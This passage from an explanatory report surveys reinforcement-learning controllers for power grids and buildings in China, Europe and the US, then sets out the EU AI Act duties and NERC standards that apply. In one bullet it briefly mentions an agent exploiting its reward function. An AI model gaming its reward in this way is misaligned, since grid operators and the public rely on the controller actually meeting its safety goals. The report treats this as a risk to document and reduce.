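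Related Chinese work was further from live control. The East China frequency study trained and tested its agents on operational data. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) automates part of the planning for the grid in Zhejiang province. Its agents adjust generators and move loads between substations in future scenarios, a task engineers would otherwise do through many rounds of simulation.

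European transmission operators have focused on tools that advise human operators. El Manyari and colleagues tested their planner on historical TenneT data, and it leaves the choice of plan to the operator. RTE and TenneT also take part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI assistants for control rooms, which uses Grid2Op for its power grid experiments. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory has developed a separate tool, also called GridMind, that uses language models to run grid analyses and explain the results. It leaves the decisions to operators. Argonne's accuracy results also come from its own tests.

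Learning-based controllers have advanced further in individual plants and buildings. Su and colleagues list deployments that include an automatic tuner on four gas turbines in Dubai, cooling systems in commercial buildings and data centres, and combustion control at four Chinese coal plants. In experiments of 60 to 90 minutes, the coal-plant controller raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.3% to 0.5%, depending on the load. The list includes no controller for a transmission grid. Su and colleagues consider safe reinforcement learning currently unsuitable for core grid dispatch because it may occasionally break a limit and conventional optimisation gives firmer assurance. They suggest starting with microgrids, buildings and programmes that shift demand, then moving to regional grids.

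### What current rules require

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a *safety component* in the supply of electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the Act's introduction narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An agent for emergency load shedding would probably qualify, but a tool used only to reduce dispatch costs might not. The developer therefore has to document the controller's purpose before deciding which duties apply.

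These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Four of the duties bear directly on a reward:

- The technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for, how its parameters matter, and why the developer made the main design choices and trade-offs. For a learned controller, this means the reward formula, its weights and the reasons for them.
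- The developer must test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. Choosing a favourable measure after training would not meet this requirement.
- The developer must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, which covers known ways in which the agent could exploit the reward.
- People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

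The Act does not prescribe a penalty weight or an acceptable blackout rate. For electricity supply, it also lets the developer assess its own compliance. A grid operator that buys a controller should therefore ask for the test results and the reward's documentation in the contract.

In North America, NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) is advisory, so it does not oblige anyone to document a reward. NERC's binding standards apply to the control room whatever software it uses. PER-003 requires certified operators in real-time positions, so a company cannot hand those positions to an agent. CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard, requires companies to record the software on critical control systems and authorise changes to it. For the highest-impact control centres, companies must also test changes before installing them and document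 the results. A newly trained policy would probably count as such a change. Neither standard requires anyone to explain why the reward deducts 50 points for an overload rather than 500, so a utility that wants that explanation must require it in its own approval process.
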